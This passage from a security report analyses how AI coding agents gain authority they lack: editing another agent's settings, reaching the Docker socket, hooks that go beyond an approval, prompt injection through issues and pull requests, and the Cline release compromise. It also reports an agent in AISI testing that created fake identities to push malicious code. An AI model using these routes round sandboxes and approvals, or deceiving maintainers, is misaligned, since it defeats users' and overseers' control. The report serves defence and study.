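But Cymulate overstates its case when it concludes that the flaw nullifies the isolation. The sandbox still limited what the agent could do during the session, and the handoff through changed settings required the user to restart the tool. That delay gives the user or a monitoring program a chance to notice the new file, though probably few people would think to look. Cymulate also had a commercial interest, since it added simulations of these attacks to its product on the day it published.

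The researchers advise users to run the whole agent inside a container or virtual machine that they control, with no access to sensitive folders. This would stop the agent from changing the user's main settings and keep a new session of the agent inside the same limits as the old one. It would not help with a project folder that the developer also opens in an ordinary editor, because the editor could still run whatever the agent had left there.

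### Agents that change each other's settings

An agent that cannot change its own settings may still be able to change another agent's. Security researcher Johann Rehberger described this in September 2025 and named it cross-agent privilege escalation. Willison (2025) explains in *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* that Rehberger had earlier shown how hidden instructions could make GitHub Copilot edit its own settings to stop asking for approval. Willison says well-designed agents had since blocked such changes, but the problem returned when a developer ran several agents in one environment. Rehberger thought vendors had not dealt with it well.

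The problem remained in March 2026, when *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents* (Kaplan, 2026) described experiments with Claude Code and Codex on Linux. Kaplan uses both agents in the same projects, one to write most of the code and the other to check and reorganise it. Both agents generally refused to weaken their own settings, or their sandboxes prevented it, but each was willing to change the other's settings.

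Refusals and sandboxes fail for different reasons. A refusal depends on the model recognising that a file is sensitive, and a model may be much better at recognising its own settings than another product's. Instructions also vary in how obvious they make their purpose, so one refusal is weak evidence that the model will refuse the next time. A sandbox does not depend on the model's judgement, but its rules name particular folders. If those rules cover only the agent's own configuration, the agent can edit the other agent's settings like any other file in the project.

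The change takes effect when the developer next starts the other agent, which loads its settings as usual. Both agents may run under the same user account, but one may have a looser approval policy, more tools or no sandbox. Kaplan compares this to start-up scripts on Windows, which run with an administrator's rights if an administrator opens the shell. He gives no success rates, so his experiments show that this was possible in March 2026 but not how reliably it worked. He also reports no general fix.

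The same file can run with different privileges even within one vendor's products. Li and colleagues note in their survey of agent skills that a skill runs in a sandbox on Anthropic's Claude API but can run with the user's full local privileges in Claude Code. An agent that writes such a file may be unable to tell which program will load it.

The problem can arise even when a developer uses only one agent. Cohen (2026), in *The hook was already in the workspace*, describes how Cursor added support for hooks in Claude Code's settings format, which was convenient for teams that already had such hooks. But in versions before 3.0.0, the agent could write a hook itself and Cursor could run it without asking the user for approval.

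Cohen recommends that a program ask before running a hook from the project, naming both the command and the file it came from. He thinks it is even better to run hooks under the same sandbox and rules as any other command from the agent. This seems more robust, because nobody has to keep a complete list of sensitive files. If Cursor later supported another product's hook format, the same limits would apply to those hooks from the start.

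### Centrally managed settings

Companies can also move the most important settings out of the project. Claude Code and Codex both support managed settings, which an administrator stores system-wide and which user or project settings cannot override. In Claude Code, the administrator can allow only centrally written permission rules and disable the mode that skips permission checks. In Codex, the administrator can specify which approval policies and sandbox modes are available.

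Suppose a company centrally requires Codex to run in its sandbox, and another agent edits the project's settings to turn the sandbox off. Codex would load the edited file but keep the sandbox on, because the company's rule overrides the project's settings. This protection works whatever led the other agent to make the change, and it does not depend on either model recognising the file.

Kaplan nevertheless thinks managed settings help only in a narrow sense. Neither product comes with a restrictive central policy, so an administrator has to write and install one. They must do this separately for every agent that might work on untrusted code, and each agent has its own long list of settings. Forgetting one agent could leave the others exposed.

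Managed settings also apply only to the agents. They would not stop a Python extension from running a program that an agent had replaced, or an editor from running a changed task, because the extension and the editor do not check the agent's permission rules. Developers who work alone may have no administrator to install the settings, but they can do it themselves. The remedy takes little effort and is worth using, particularly in companies where people run several agents, but it does not prevent most indirect execution through project files.

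### Services that act at once

The Docker finding involves no waiting. Docker lets developers run programs in containers, which are isolated environments with their own files. A background service creates the containers and can give them access to folders on the computer. Other programs send requests to this service through a socket, a local connection point.

AkitaOnRails' *AI-Jail* (2026), an update on a sandboxing tool, explains that this service runs as root and can share any folder on the machine with a container. Docker's documentation therefore warns that only trusted users should control the service. On an ordinary Linux installation, a program that can send it requests effectively has root privileges.

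Lisichkin tested whether agents in Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI could use Docker Desktop on a Mac to get past their limits. Unlike Antigravity, all three had sandboxes that denied everything by default. But when the user had allowed network access, the agent could contact Docker's service and have it start a container with access to the user's home folder, including files the agent had no permission to change. The sandbox restricted the agent's process throughout, but its rules did not apply to Docker.

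The three vendors received almost the same report and reached different conclusions:

- Cursor treated the flaw as high severity and fixed it. NVD's *CVE-2026-73218* lists version 3.0.0 as the first safe version.
- OpenAI agreed that the behaviour was unintended and paid for the report, but classed it as informational. It said that Codex's current permission model blocks local sockets unless the user's active profile explicitly allows them.
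- The Gemini CLI team did not consider it a bug, because the documentation already described the risk.

Whether this counts as privilege laundering depends partly on how strictly one reads the working definition. The agent lacks permission to change the home folder, but Docker has it. However, Docker carries out the request immediately, so the agent leaves nothing behind for later use, and a request is at best a marginal artifact. Including the case as an indirect form of laundering still seems sensible, because the agent gains authority in the same way and the definition sets no minimum delay.

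Delay matters for defence because a person or scanner may have time to examine a changed settings file before anything loads it. With a live service, the safeguard must block the connection or limit the request as it arrives.

OpenAI has a reasonable point that a user who explicitly allows the socket has made a decision. But a user who wants the agent to test software in a container may not realise that allowing the socket can also expose the home folder, and the decision covers that access only if the user understood it. A warning in the documentation is weaker evidence of a decision, because many users won't have read it.

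AI-Jail's developer responded by turning Docker access off by default and warning anyone who turns it on. This makes an informed decision more likely without preventing legitimate work. It does not limit what the agent can do with Docker once access is on, so it best suits people who need containers only occasionally.

Microsoft (2026) describes a related mistake in AutoGen Studio, a research prototype for building agents. One of its local services accepted connections only from web pages that came from the same machine, which kept out ordinary websites. But an agent running on that machine also counted as local, and content the agent opened in its browser could too. The attack Microsoft describes does not work on current builds. A service that agents can reach needs to check who is making a request and what that caller may do, because a connection from the same machine no longer shows that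 the request came from the user.

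## When a person approves a command

An approval prompt looks like a direct remedy for privilege laundering, because it asks a person for a fresh decision before a command runs.

Approval is meant to limit an agent to actions that a person has agreed to. The harness shows each action the agent proposes to a person who knows the task, and that person refuses it if it looks wrong. This works only if the prompt identifies the action correctly, the harness runs only that action under the approval, and the person can foresee what the action will do and gives it some thought.

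Prompts generally do show the right command. The other assumptions are weaker, and two papers from September 2026 examine why.

### A commit that took in too much

Wang gives an example in which nobody does anything wrong. A developer approves an exact Git command that creates a commit, which is a record of a set of changes. Like many projects, this one has a hook that adds every changed file to each commit. The developer has edited a scratch file that they don't want to include. Later, the agent runs the approved command word for word, and the hook adds the scratch file to the commit.

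This happened in nine of 20 runs with Claude Code (45%). In ten others, the model tried to commit only some of the changes, and Claude Code refused because the narrower command did not match the approved one. In the remaining run, the model never tried to commit. Claude Code therefore compared commands fairly strictly, but this did not protect against the hook, which was not part of the command.

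Wang designed the project to contain both the hook and the unwanted edit, so the 45% is not an estimate of how often this happens in ordinary work. The example does show that a person can approve a command without agreeing to its result, even when the harness runs exactly that command.

### Everything a command sets off

*Agent Approval Laundering* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies the same gap more formally. One of its examples is a package installation in Vite, a popular tool for building websites. An agent asked to run the project's usual install command. The approval record identified the command correctly and showed that it would start a process, but did not mention any change to files. The package manager then also ran a script that the project had set to run after every installation, and wrote a file in the project folder.

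The researchers call an approval closure-bound if its record covers every kind of effect that the command could set off:

∀τ ∈ C_Γ(a, m, s₀): Eff_Ω(τ) ⊆ Rep_Ω(p)

- a is the approved command, m is the set of project scripts and settings that can add steps to it, and s₀ is the state of the machine when it starts. Γ stands for how the developer tools involved behave.
- C_Γ(a, m, s₀) is the execution closure, which contains every run that could follow from that starting point. Each τ is one such run, and ∀ means "for every".
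- Ω is a list of six kinds of effect: starting a process, changing a file, changing environment settings, using the network, using a container, and using an outside tool through MCP, a common standard for connecting agents to tools.
- Eff_Ω(τ) is the set of effects that occur in the run, and Rep_Ω(p) is the set that the approval record p lists. The sign ⊆ means that everything on the left also appears on the right.

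In the Vite example, the record listed only a process, but the run also involved a file, so the approval was not closure-bound. One run like this is enough to disprove the property, but a run with nothing missing from the record does not establish it, because the same command might behave differently next time.

The condition only penalises omissions. A record that listed all six effects for every command would always satisfy it, but would be useless to the person deciding. A good record must also leave out effects that are unlikely to happen.

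The closure covers only what happens until the command's workflow finishes, goes quiet or reaches another request that needs its own approval. Suppose an agent asks to edit the maintenance script that an administrator's scheduled job runs every night. A record that lists only the file change would be complete, because the edit does nothing else before it finishes. The scheduler starts a new process that night, so anything the script then deletes falls outside the closure. Closure-bound approval therefore handles indirect effects much better than delayed ones.

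### Why the command alone cannot settle the matter

Zhang and colleagues prove that, in some cases, no policy can correctly decide whether to approve or refuse a request by looking only at the record.

Suppose an agent requests the same install command in two projects, and the approval records are identical. In the first project, the installation does only what the record lists, so the right response is to allow it. In the second, somebody has added a script that changes other files, so the right response is to ask again. A policy based only on the record can't distinguish the two cases, so it must either allow both installations or ask again about both, and either way it is wrong about one of them.

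Choosing at random does not help. Suppose the policy allows the command with probability x. It is right about the first project with probability x and right about the second with probability at most 1 − x. These probabilities add up to at most 1, so the policy cannot be guaranteed to be right about both.

The same reasoning applies to a person who knows only what the prompt shows. A developer who has read the install script knows more and may well decide correctly. The proof also allows for cautious policies, which can refuse both requests or allow both inside a sandbox that blocks the doubtful effects. But refusing both stops legitimate work, and developers install packages all the time.

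### Working out the effects in advance

If the record lacks the necessary information, an obvious response is to add some. Zhang and colleagues compared 111 approval records with what happened when the commands ran. The commands covered nine mechanisms, including package installation, build scripts, Git hooks and editor tasks. The researchers then asked how many gaps extra information could have closed:

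| Information available before the command runs | Records that missed at least one effect |
|---|---|
| What the approval record listed | 40 of 111 |
| The same, plus general knowledge of what such commands do | 17 of 111 |
| The same, plus the project's own scripts and settings | 13 of 111 |

General knowledge closed most of the gaps, as it would have in the Vite case. It failed for some calls to outside tools, where a short settings file in the project determined whether the tool was on the same machine or across the network. All 13 remaining gaps came from test projects the researchers had built. In 11 runs on real public projects, the number of incomplete records fell from ten to two and then to none.

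The researchers chose these cases because the commands could set off further steps, so 40 in 111 is not a rate for everyday approvals. Zhang and colleagues found gaps in Claude Code, GitHub Copilot CLI and Qwen Code and reported them privately to the three vendors. Their paper lists no patches. The gaps result partly from the ordinary, documented behaviour of developer tools.

In the more demanding test, the researchers wrote a program to predict effects from a project's scripts and settings before anything ran. They recorded its predictions for 18 new workflows, then ran the workflows. One failed during setup. On the other 17, the predictions included an average of about 93% of the effects that occurred (recall of 0.926), and an average of about 94% of the predicted effects did occur (precision of 0.941). Predictions from the command alone had the same precision but a recall of only 0.770.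 Adding the better predictions to the approval records cut the number of missing effects from ten to three.

This is a promising result from a small test. Its main weakness is probably that the six labels are coarse. "Changes a file" covers both a harmless temporary file and a script that an administrator's job will run, and a person deciding whether to approve the command would want to know which. The researchers say a product could add details such as the network destination, but they did not test predictions that specific.

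### Six ways to stretch an approval

Hidden effects are only part of the problem that Wang describes. A harness can also apply an approval to a request that the approval was never meant to cover. Wang states both failures in one condition. Let G be an approval, c a later call and σ the state of the machine. The approval fails if the harness runs c without asking again and either c falls outside G, or

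E(c, σ) ⊄ Perm_G(c)

Here E(c, σ) is everything the call does on that machine, including through other programs it starts, and Perm_G(c) is what the approval permits. The sign ⊄ means that at least one effect is not permitted.

Wang tested six classes of failure in Claude Code, with two versions of the tool class. The table also shows the results with a prototype defence called the Approval Token.

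| Class | What goes beyond the approval | Without token | With token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | A program started by the approved command reads a file that the approval did not mention | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Argument | A project hook adds to what the approved command does | 9 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Temporal | A later session relies on an earlier session's approval | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Tool (different tool) | The agent tries to get a similar result with an unapproved tool | 0 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
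| Tool (same name) | The approved command name leads to an unexpected program | 20 of 20 | Not tested |
| Delegation | A helper agent relies on the main agent's approval | 18 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| Semantic | The description of a command leaves out the file it touches | 2 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

One of the same-name runs shows how little the model's own caution may help. The agent had permission to read files but not to change them. The model identified a way to misuse the read permission to make a change, and declined to use it. But the command it had just used to read a file had already made an unauthorised change, because the command's name led to a different program.

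The Approval Token is a code that a separate program computes with a secret key. It ties an approval to the person, agent, session, tool, arguments, approved scope and expiry time. Before each call, the defence checks for a valid matching token and blocks the call if there is none.

The token stopped the temporal and delegation failures because the session or the agent had changed, and the harness could detect the change. It did not stop the hook in the commit example, where the agent, session, tool and command were all as approved. Git started the hook as a separate process, one level below the call that the token covers. The scope failures arose in the same way. In the one argument case that the token stopped, the model had added a harmless extra command to the approved one.

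Checking whether the project had changed since the approval would not have helped either, because the hook was there from the beginning. Wang concludes that a defence would have to work out what the command will do before the person approves it, but did not test one. The predictions by Zhang and colleagues are a step towards such a defence.

These figures are provisional. The paper is a working draft about one harness and one model. Claude Code loaded a summary of an earlier session into every run of the main study, so the repetitions were not fully independent. The temporal test used an invented earlier session. The token results come mostly from replaying recorded runs, although the token also blocked the call in all six live tests of the temporal and delegation classes. None of those six sessions finished its task afterwards, and Wang did not test whether the token would let a properly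 authorised helper agent through. The draft lists no patch for the behaviour Wang measured.

### Two meanings of "approval laundering"

Both papers call their subject approval laundering, but they define it differently. Zhang and colleagues use the term when a correct record of a command leaves out at least one kind of effect, whether or not anybody would have objected. Wang uses it for actions that go beyond what a stated policy says each approval permits.

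The difference affects which cases count. Zhang and colleagues count a package installation that writes its usual files as approval laundering if the record omits those files. Wang's policy would probably permit the installation, because it allows what a command normally does. Wang does count a helper agent that relies on somebody else's approval, even if the record lists every effect.

Neither definition is the same as privilege laundering, because both papers include cases in which the agent wrote nothing for another program to run, and cases in which the approved command had no more authority than the agent did. The Vite project's developers chose the script that ran after installation. If an agent had written that script inside its sandbox, and a user had then approved the install command to run outside it, the script would have gained authority that the agent lacked. The approval would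 not have covered the script unless the user knew what the agent had added.

### When an administrator runs the agent's script

The gap between a command and its effects matters most when the person has much more authority than the agent. Suppose an administrator asks a coding agent for a script that frees up disk space. The agent can write to one folder and has no access to system files, but the administrator runs the finished script as root.

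In this case the administrator is the later executor, and the harness may not be involved. The administrator types the command in an ordinary terminal, so no permission rule, classifier or Approval Token applies. The command contains little more than the script's name. If the script also removes old user accounts, it uses the administrator's authority to do something the agent could not have done itself.

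An administrator can make an informed decision by reading the script carefully, at least about what its text plainly does. The command alone is not enough, for the reason in Zhang and colleagues' proof. A harmless script and a harmful one can have the same name and description, so an administrator who sees only those cannot tell them apart. The script might also change after the administrator has read it, which is a reason to consider single-use approvals that apply only to the exact files approved.

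Many people seem to recognise the danger of giving an agent this much power directly. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed a larger group. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 56.1% said they would never grant an agent root access. One interviewee said they would be extremely careful about letting an agent install drivers or change system settings, and would probably make such changes themselves.

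Refusing an agent root access and having a person make the change is a sound precaution if the person works out the change independently. It achieves much less if the person runs the agent's script as root, since the agent's commands then run with the access it was denied. A strict limit on the agent can even make this more likely, because the agent can't finish the job and has to hand the last step to somebody who can.

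Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 51% found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found that uninformative approval prompts contributed to 31 of them. In their example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

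These studies mainly concern developers, so they are indirect evidence about administrators. Even so, it seems sensible for administrators to run an agent's script first on a test machine, or under an account that can access only the folders the script needs. Either precaution limits the damage from a line the administrator missed.

### Approval fatigue

People often do not consider each request, though the argument so far has assumed that they do. Anthropic calls it approval fatigue when people see so many prompts that they stop paying close attention.

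In its August 2026 announcement about auto mode, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it had reported in March. This high rate is weaker evidence of carelessness than it appears, because most prompts probably concern safe commands, and a careful person would approve nearly all of those too.

Anthropic's test with a planted dangerous command, which few developers refused, is more informative because the command clearly should have been refused. According to the website Hyrax, people blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automatic classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue therefore seems to make people less likely to block a dangerous command, but most failed to block it even early in a session.

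Hyrax also reports, secondhand, that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes. People may read a plan more carefully than a single command because the plan explains what the agent intends to do. They may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as disliking the design, so the comparison with single commands is only suggestive.

People's reports of their own behavior also support this. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 20.6% approved them by default, and 33.6% had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain privileges. This is a reasonable way to ration attention, but it depends on the prompt showing that a request is of that kind, and a prompt to run a build script may not show it.

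Wu and colleagues found that 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. The difference was not statistically significant. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to do this than those who did not (70% against 43%). That gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more requests.

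In the survey, developers who inspected the exact changes to files were less likely to approve destructive or privileged commands without scrutiny. This correlation doesn't establish that inspecting the changes made them more cautious, though it makes sense that people decide better when they have something concrete to check.

### The cost of asking more often

If approvals miss important effects, a vendor could request approval for more effects. Zhang and colleagues tried a policy that requested another decision whenever a project's files suggested extra steps, further effects or a warning. This led to requests in 17 of the 18 new workflows. Of the 17 workflows that ran, nine led to a request even though they had no effects beyond those suggested by the command alone. The researchers warn that asking too broadly could cause approval fatigue.

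Clearer wording alone doesn't solve the problem. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. Every prompt described the action in plain language, including any data, recipient or amount of money involved.

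One group had to approve every action. Its members spent an average of 142 seconds on all their decisions, or about eight seconds per decision, and approved 40% of the actions that went beyond the task. Most let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, about a third let it permanently delete an old work timesheet, and about a fifth let it announce their trip publicly.

Another group set rules in advance, which reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11. These participants mostly chose to have the agent ask them each time, and they approved 67% of the out-of-task actions it asked about. Their own rules determined which prompts they saw, so the two groups' percentages are not strictly comparable. But the result gives little reason to think that people who see fewer prompts will examine each one more closely.

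Some participants may have wanted the extra help. If so, they made a new decision about an action they understood, and no laundering occurred. The study also put no real money or files at risk. It still suggests that approval is a weak safeguard against an agent that gradually expands its task, because many people will agree to each addition.

Another approach is to let the agent work and have the user decide at the end. Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. The agent can inspect and undo its own changes, but it cannot accept them. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects. In the other three, the changes were still waiting for the user to accept or reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as usual and interrupted the user less.

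This design helps with files that trusted programs run later. Other programs see the original files until the user accepts the agent's changes, so an editor or scheduled job should have nothing new to run before then. YoloFS cannot undo an agent's reading of a password, so it asks for permission before allowing access to sensitive files. It also cannot recall messages that the agent has already sent over the network. The user still has to find one bad change among many good ones, as does anyone who reviews an agent's pull request.

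## Pull requests and pipelines

Developers who share a project usually check each other's work through pull requests, and many now check agents' work the same way. Once somebody merges a change into the main version, other developers download it and the project's pipeline builds it, whether a person or an agent wrote it.

A merge is therefore an endorsement. It turns a proposal that almost anyone could have written into code that the project trusts. Different people and programs act at each stage, with different authority:

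| Stage | What happens | Whose authority it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A person or agent submits code with a title and description | The contributor's, which may be almost none |
| Before the merge | A pipeline builds and tests the code, and an AI reviewer may read it | The pipeline's, or that of the person who runs the reviewer |
| Merge | A maintainer or an automatic rule accepts the code | The right to change the main version |
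| After the merge | A pipeline builds the main version and may publish it | Publishing and cloud credentials |

CodeAnt AI, which sells code-review software, describes what happens when someone opens a pull request on Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for hosting projects. The service checks the project's rules, such as a minimum number of reviewers, and can start a pipeline that builds and tests the code. Such a pipeline runs code that nobody has accepted yet. By default, GitHub withholds a project's secrets when it tests a pull request from an outsider's copy of the project. But projects can also set up jobs that have access to secrets even though outsiders can trigger them, and those jobs need much more care.

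An agent can gain the use of a project's authority when a reviewer merges its change and a pipeline later runs that change with release credentials. Outsiders can gain it before any merge if the pipeline includes an agent that acts on what they write. Code review may stop a harmful change from being merged, but it comes too late for text that a pipeline has already acted on.

### Pipelines that act on outsiders' text

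Many projects use an agent to sort incoming bug reports, which GitHub calls issues. Anyone can write an issue, so the agent reads untrusted text, often on a machine that holds credentials.

Google used such an agent for the Gemini CLI project. *A WIF Of Fresh Access* (Lisichkin, 17 August 2026) describes how a public issue could have led to control of a Google Cloud project. Instructions in the issue could make the agent run commands on the pipeline's machine. The maintainers had listed the few tools the agent was supposed to have, but current versions of Gemini CLI no longer read that list format, so the agent could use every tool. The machine also held cloud credentials for an account that could impersonate more powerful accounts.

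Lisichkin demonstrated this in a copy of the workflow, after relaxing the agent's instructions so it would reliably attempt the command. This shows that the permissions were wrong, but not how often the real agent would have obeyed. He reports no actual attack, and Google said the cloud project was a sandbox used only for sorting issues. However, the excessive permission came from a setup script that Google also offered to other organisations.

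Pillar reported the problem on 11 June. Google introduced the main fixes by 17 June and confirmed on 14 August that the problem was fixed. It tightened the agent's tool limits, hid the credentials file from the agent and corrected the script. Correcting the script does not withdraw permissions it has already granted, so organisations that ran the old version should check their settings.

The agent in this case read input. It resembles Hardy's compiler more than the nightly job because it already had access to powerful credentials, which an outsider could have used through it.

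An earlier flaw in the same project could have let an attacker bypass review. *My Agentic Trust Issues* (Lisichkin, 2026) reported in May that a public issue could be used to compromise the whole repository. According to SecurityWeek, an attacker could have obtained a token with full write access and put code directly into the main version. Google fixed the flaw, but the fix enforced tool limits only in the newer format, which the issue-sorting workflow did not use.

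### The Cline package

The case of Cline, an open-source coding agent, fits the working definition more closely and ended with an unauthorised release. On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added a separate agent to sort issues, and anyone with a GitHub account could trigger it. Security researcher Adnan Khan found that an issue's title could make this agent run commands (*Clinejection*).

The agent had a restricted GitHub token and no publishing credentials, but it could write to a cache that the project's workflows shared. The nightly release loaded software from that cache while it had access to the credentials for publishing Cline, which also worked for ordinary releases. The cached software was the artifact, the nightly release was the later executor, and nobody reviewed the software before the release used it.

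Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and got no substantive answer until he published it on 9 February. Cline then removed the issue-sorting workflow, stopped using the cache in release jobs and replaced its credentials. However, it deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry that distributes its command-line program, and left the exposed one active.

On 17 February, an unknown party used that token to publish version 2.3.0, which also installed OpenClaw, another AI agent. Version 2.3.0 was available for about eight hours before Cline released 2.4.0, deprecated 2.3.0 and revoked the right token. The Hacker News (2026) notes that Cline's editor extensions were unaffected.

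The measured harm was limited. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) relays an estimate of about 4,000 downloads, but the number of affected machines may be lower because one developer or automated system can download a package several times. Microsoft saw a small but noticeable rise in OpenClaw installations that day. Endor Labs' *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* rated the overall impact as low. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) says that no malicious code was delivered, since OpenClaw is a legitimate program, but this understates the problem of installing an agent on people's computers without their consent.

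The issue-sorting agent is also a less certain entry point than LWN's headline suggests. Khan found signs that somebody tampered with the cache between 31 January and 3 February, and he considers the agent the most obvious route, but he could not confirm it. The weakness he reported involved an agent that read issues, while in the release itself Cline was the target and the altered package installed OpenClaw.

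### Text that the reviewer cannot see

An agent can also read a pull request on someone's behalf and act with that person's rights. Manifold Security published an example on 21 July 2026. eSecurity Planet's *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* explains that an attacker with access to one project could hide instructions in a pull request's description. The web page did not display them, but Azure DevOps passed them to a developer's AI assistant. If the developer asked the assistant to review the pull request, it could follow the instructions using the developer's access to other projects.

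*Invisible Ink* (2026) describes a proof of concept that leaked data from those projects. Microsoft had acknowledged and triaged the report, steps that come before a fix.

The agent was again a reader and a confused deputy. The developer did choose to request a review, but that request only authorized the agent to read one proposal and comment on it. The developer could not have approved the hidden instructions, even by looking more carefully, because the page did not show them.

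### An agent that wrote the pull request

In July 2026, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, according to the *Incident Report* from AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. AISI was testing whether models could solve a cybersecurity challenge, with open internet access and the model developers' misuse filters switched off. The agent researched the project's maintainers and created fake identities to press one of them to accept the code. A maintainer spotted the problem and refused.

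When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent changed it and kept arguing for a merge. SC Media reports that a second account, also created by the agent, claimed to have reviewed the code independently. The person arguing with these accounts did not realise they belonged to an AI agent.

AISI found no real-world harm and worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind. It also warned that the margin between success and failure was sometimes narrow because it depended on people being alert. The case is good evidence that human review can stop a deliberate attempt by an agent, but it is one case, and the agent's behaviour may have made the maintainer more suspicious than an ordinary-looking proposal would have.

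### How much review takes place

Large studies of code review mostly measure activity. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in popular GitHub projects. About 61% had no recorded review, and only 16% showed any human participation.

In projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, the share with visible human participation was almost the same, at 30.1% for agents and 30.8% for people. The figures above therefore do not show that people take less care with agents' work. The form of participation did differ, as about 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, compared with under 2% on those by people. Maintainers may read code without leaving a comment, so the true level of human review is probably higher in both groups.

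He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed one software company from January 2024 to April 2026, covering 196,212 pull requests. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. The number of pull requests per reviewer had doubled, and the company had moved much of the work to automated reviewers:

| Share of pull requests with | Early in the study | By the end |
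|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |

Silent human approvals stayed at about half of all pull requests. Developers did not undo changes more often, which is some evidence that quality did not suddenly fall, but this measure would miss unnoticed flaws, including deliberately hidden ones. AI-authored changes also took about 20% longer from first human review to merge, so reviewers were not simply approving them without scrutiny.

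Reviewers seem to check a change more carefully when it is obviously sensitive. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) identified 1,293 security-related pull requests by agents and found that projects merged them less often and took longer to review them than other pull requests. This extra scrutiny helps less if a change to permissions or release steps is included in what looks like an ordinary bug fix.

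Most pull requests from agents are not attacks, and their code may be no more dangerous than other code. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared classes of security weakness in pull requests by five coding agents and by people, and found no class that was more common overall in the agents' code. Light review may therefore usually do little damage. It is unclear how well people catch the rare harmful change. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that studies of repositories offer limited insight into how individual reviewers assess AI-written code.

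### What automated reviewers catch

The evidence about automated reviewers is better. In *CyberDual* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), AI attackers planted exploitable flaws in copies of 14 widely used software libraries, and three AI reviewers tried to find and repair them. The researchers ran an exploit for each flaw before and after review, so a reviewer got no credit for a convincing report if the exploit still worked.

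Across 1,088 working attacks, the reviewers caught between 85% and 91%. The share that survived depended heavily on how the attacker had worked:

| What the attacker had | Attacks | Survived Claude Sonnet 5 | Survived Claude Opus 4.8 | Survived GPT-6-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A task description | 349 | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| The project's real solution to imitate | 312 | 13.9% | 13.3% | 5.4% |
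| A history of 50 to 199 real changes in which to spread the flaw | 427 | 24.4% | 17.1% | 19.4% |

The harder conditions also involved different tasks, so their results alone do not prove that a long history hides flaws. In a direct test of this, Sonnet 5 reviewed the same 143 attacks in two forms. It caught 90% when it saw only the edited changes and those that depended on them, but 80% when it saw the whole history. Smaller pull requests should therefore help, at least for this reviewer.

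Under the strict scoring, an attack counted as surviving if a reviewer rejected the change but repaired the wrong code. This accounted for 79 of the 100 attacks that survived GPT-6-Sol. A project that discarded rejected changes would probably have kept most of those 79 out. However, the reviewers had an easier job than usual because the researchers told them which kind of flaw to look for.

Rejecting more changes has drawbacks, and so does letting a reviewer edit them. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) asked three models to review and fix five pull requests that were already correct. Claude Haiku 4.5 altered the code in 16 of 25 runs, while Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1 altered it in every run, and Fable removed the new feature five times. When the models had an external program to check for rule violations, they left the code alone in all 75 runs. The sample is small, but if an automated reviewer can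 edit code, somebody needs to check its edits too.

### When a merge is a fresh decision

Review prevents privilege laundering when the person who merges a change is authorized to approve its effects, reads the version that will run, and can tell from it what those effects will be. Suppose an agent with no release credentials fixes a spelling mistake in a program's menu, and a maintainer reads the one changed line and merges it. The pipeline then publishes the program with authority the agent lacked, but the maintainer knowingly approved that result.

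A maintainer who reads only a pull request's description can easily approve changes it doesn't mention. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) found that 1.7% of agents' pull requests had descriptions that seriously mismatched the code, for example by understating the scope of a change or claiming changes that were not there. These took 3.5 times as long to merge, so reviewers may often notice the mismatch. The rate is low, but it comes from ordinary work, not from agents trying to mislead anyone.

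The code that a reviewer reads may also differ from the code that runs. The 2024 backdoor in xz Utils, a compression program included in most Linux systems, is an example, although a human attacker planted it. Yang and colleagues recount that the attacker contributed honestly for years and then hid data in test files. A build script included only in the release archives activated the data, so reading every line of the project's public code would not have revealed the script. The backdoor reached prerelease versions of major Linux distributions, which withdrew it after an engineer found it by chance.

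A flaw spread over many changes is harder to classify when every line is visible but the changes are dangerous only in combination. By the standard used for the administrator who misses a harmful line, this is a failed review, not privilege laundering. That seems right if the reviewer had a realistic chance of noticing the combined effect. A reviewer with more than a hundred changes to read may have little chance of noticing it, and the merge is then weak evidence that anyone accepted it.

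A maintainer may be allowed to merge changes into the main branch without ever having had access to the project's publishing or cloud credentials. If that maintainer merges a change to the pipeline, the new steps may use those credentials. The maintainer has made a new decision to accept the code, but had no right to authorize that use of the credentials.

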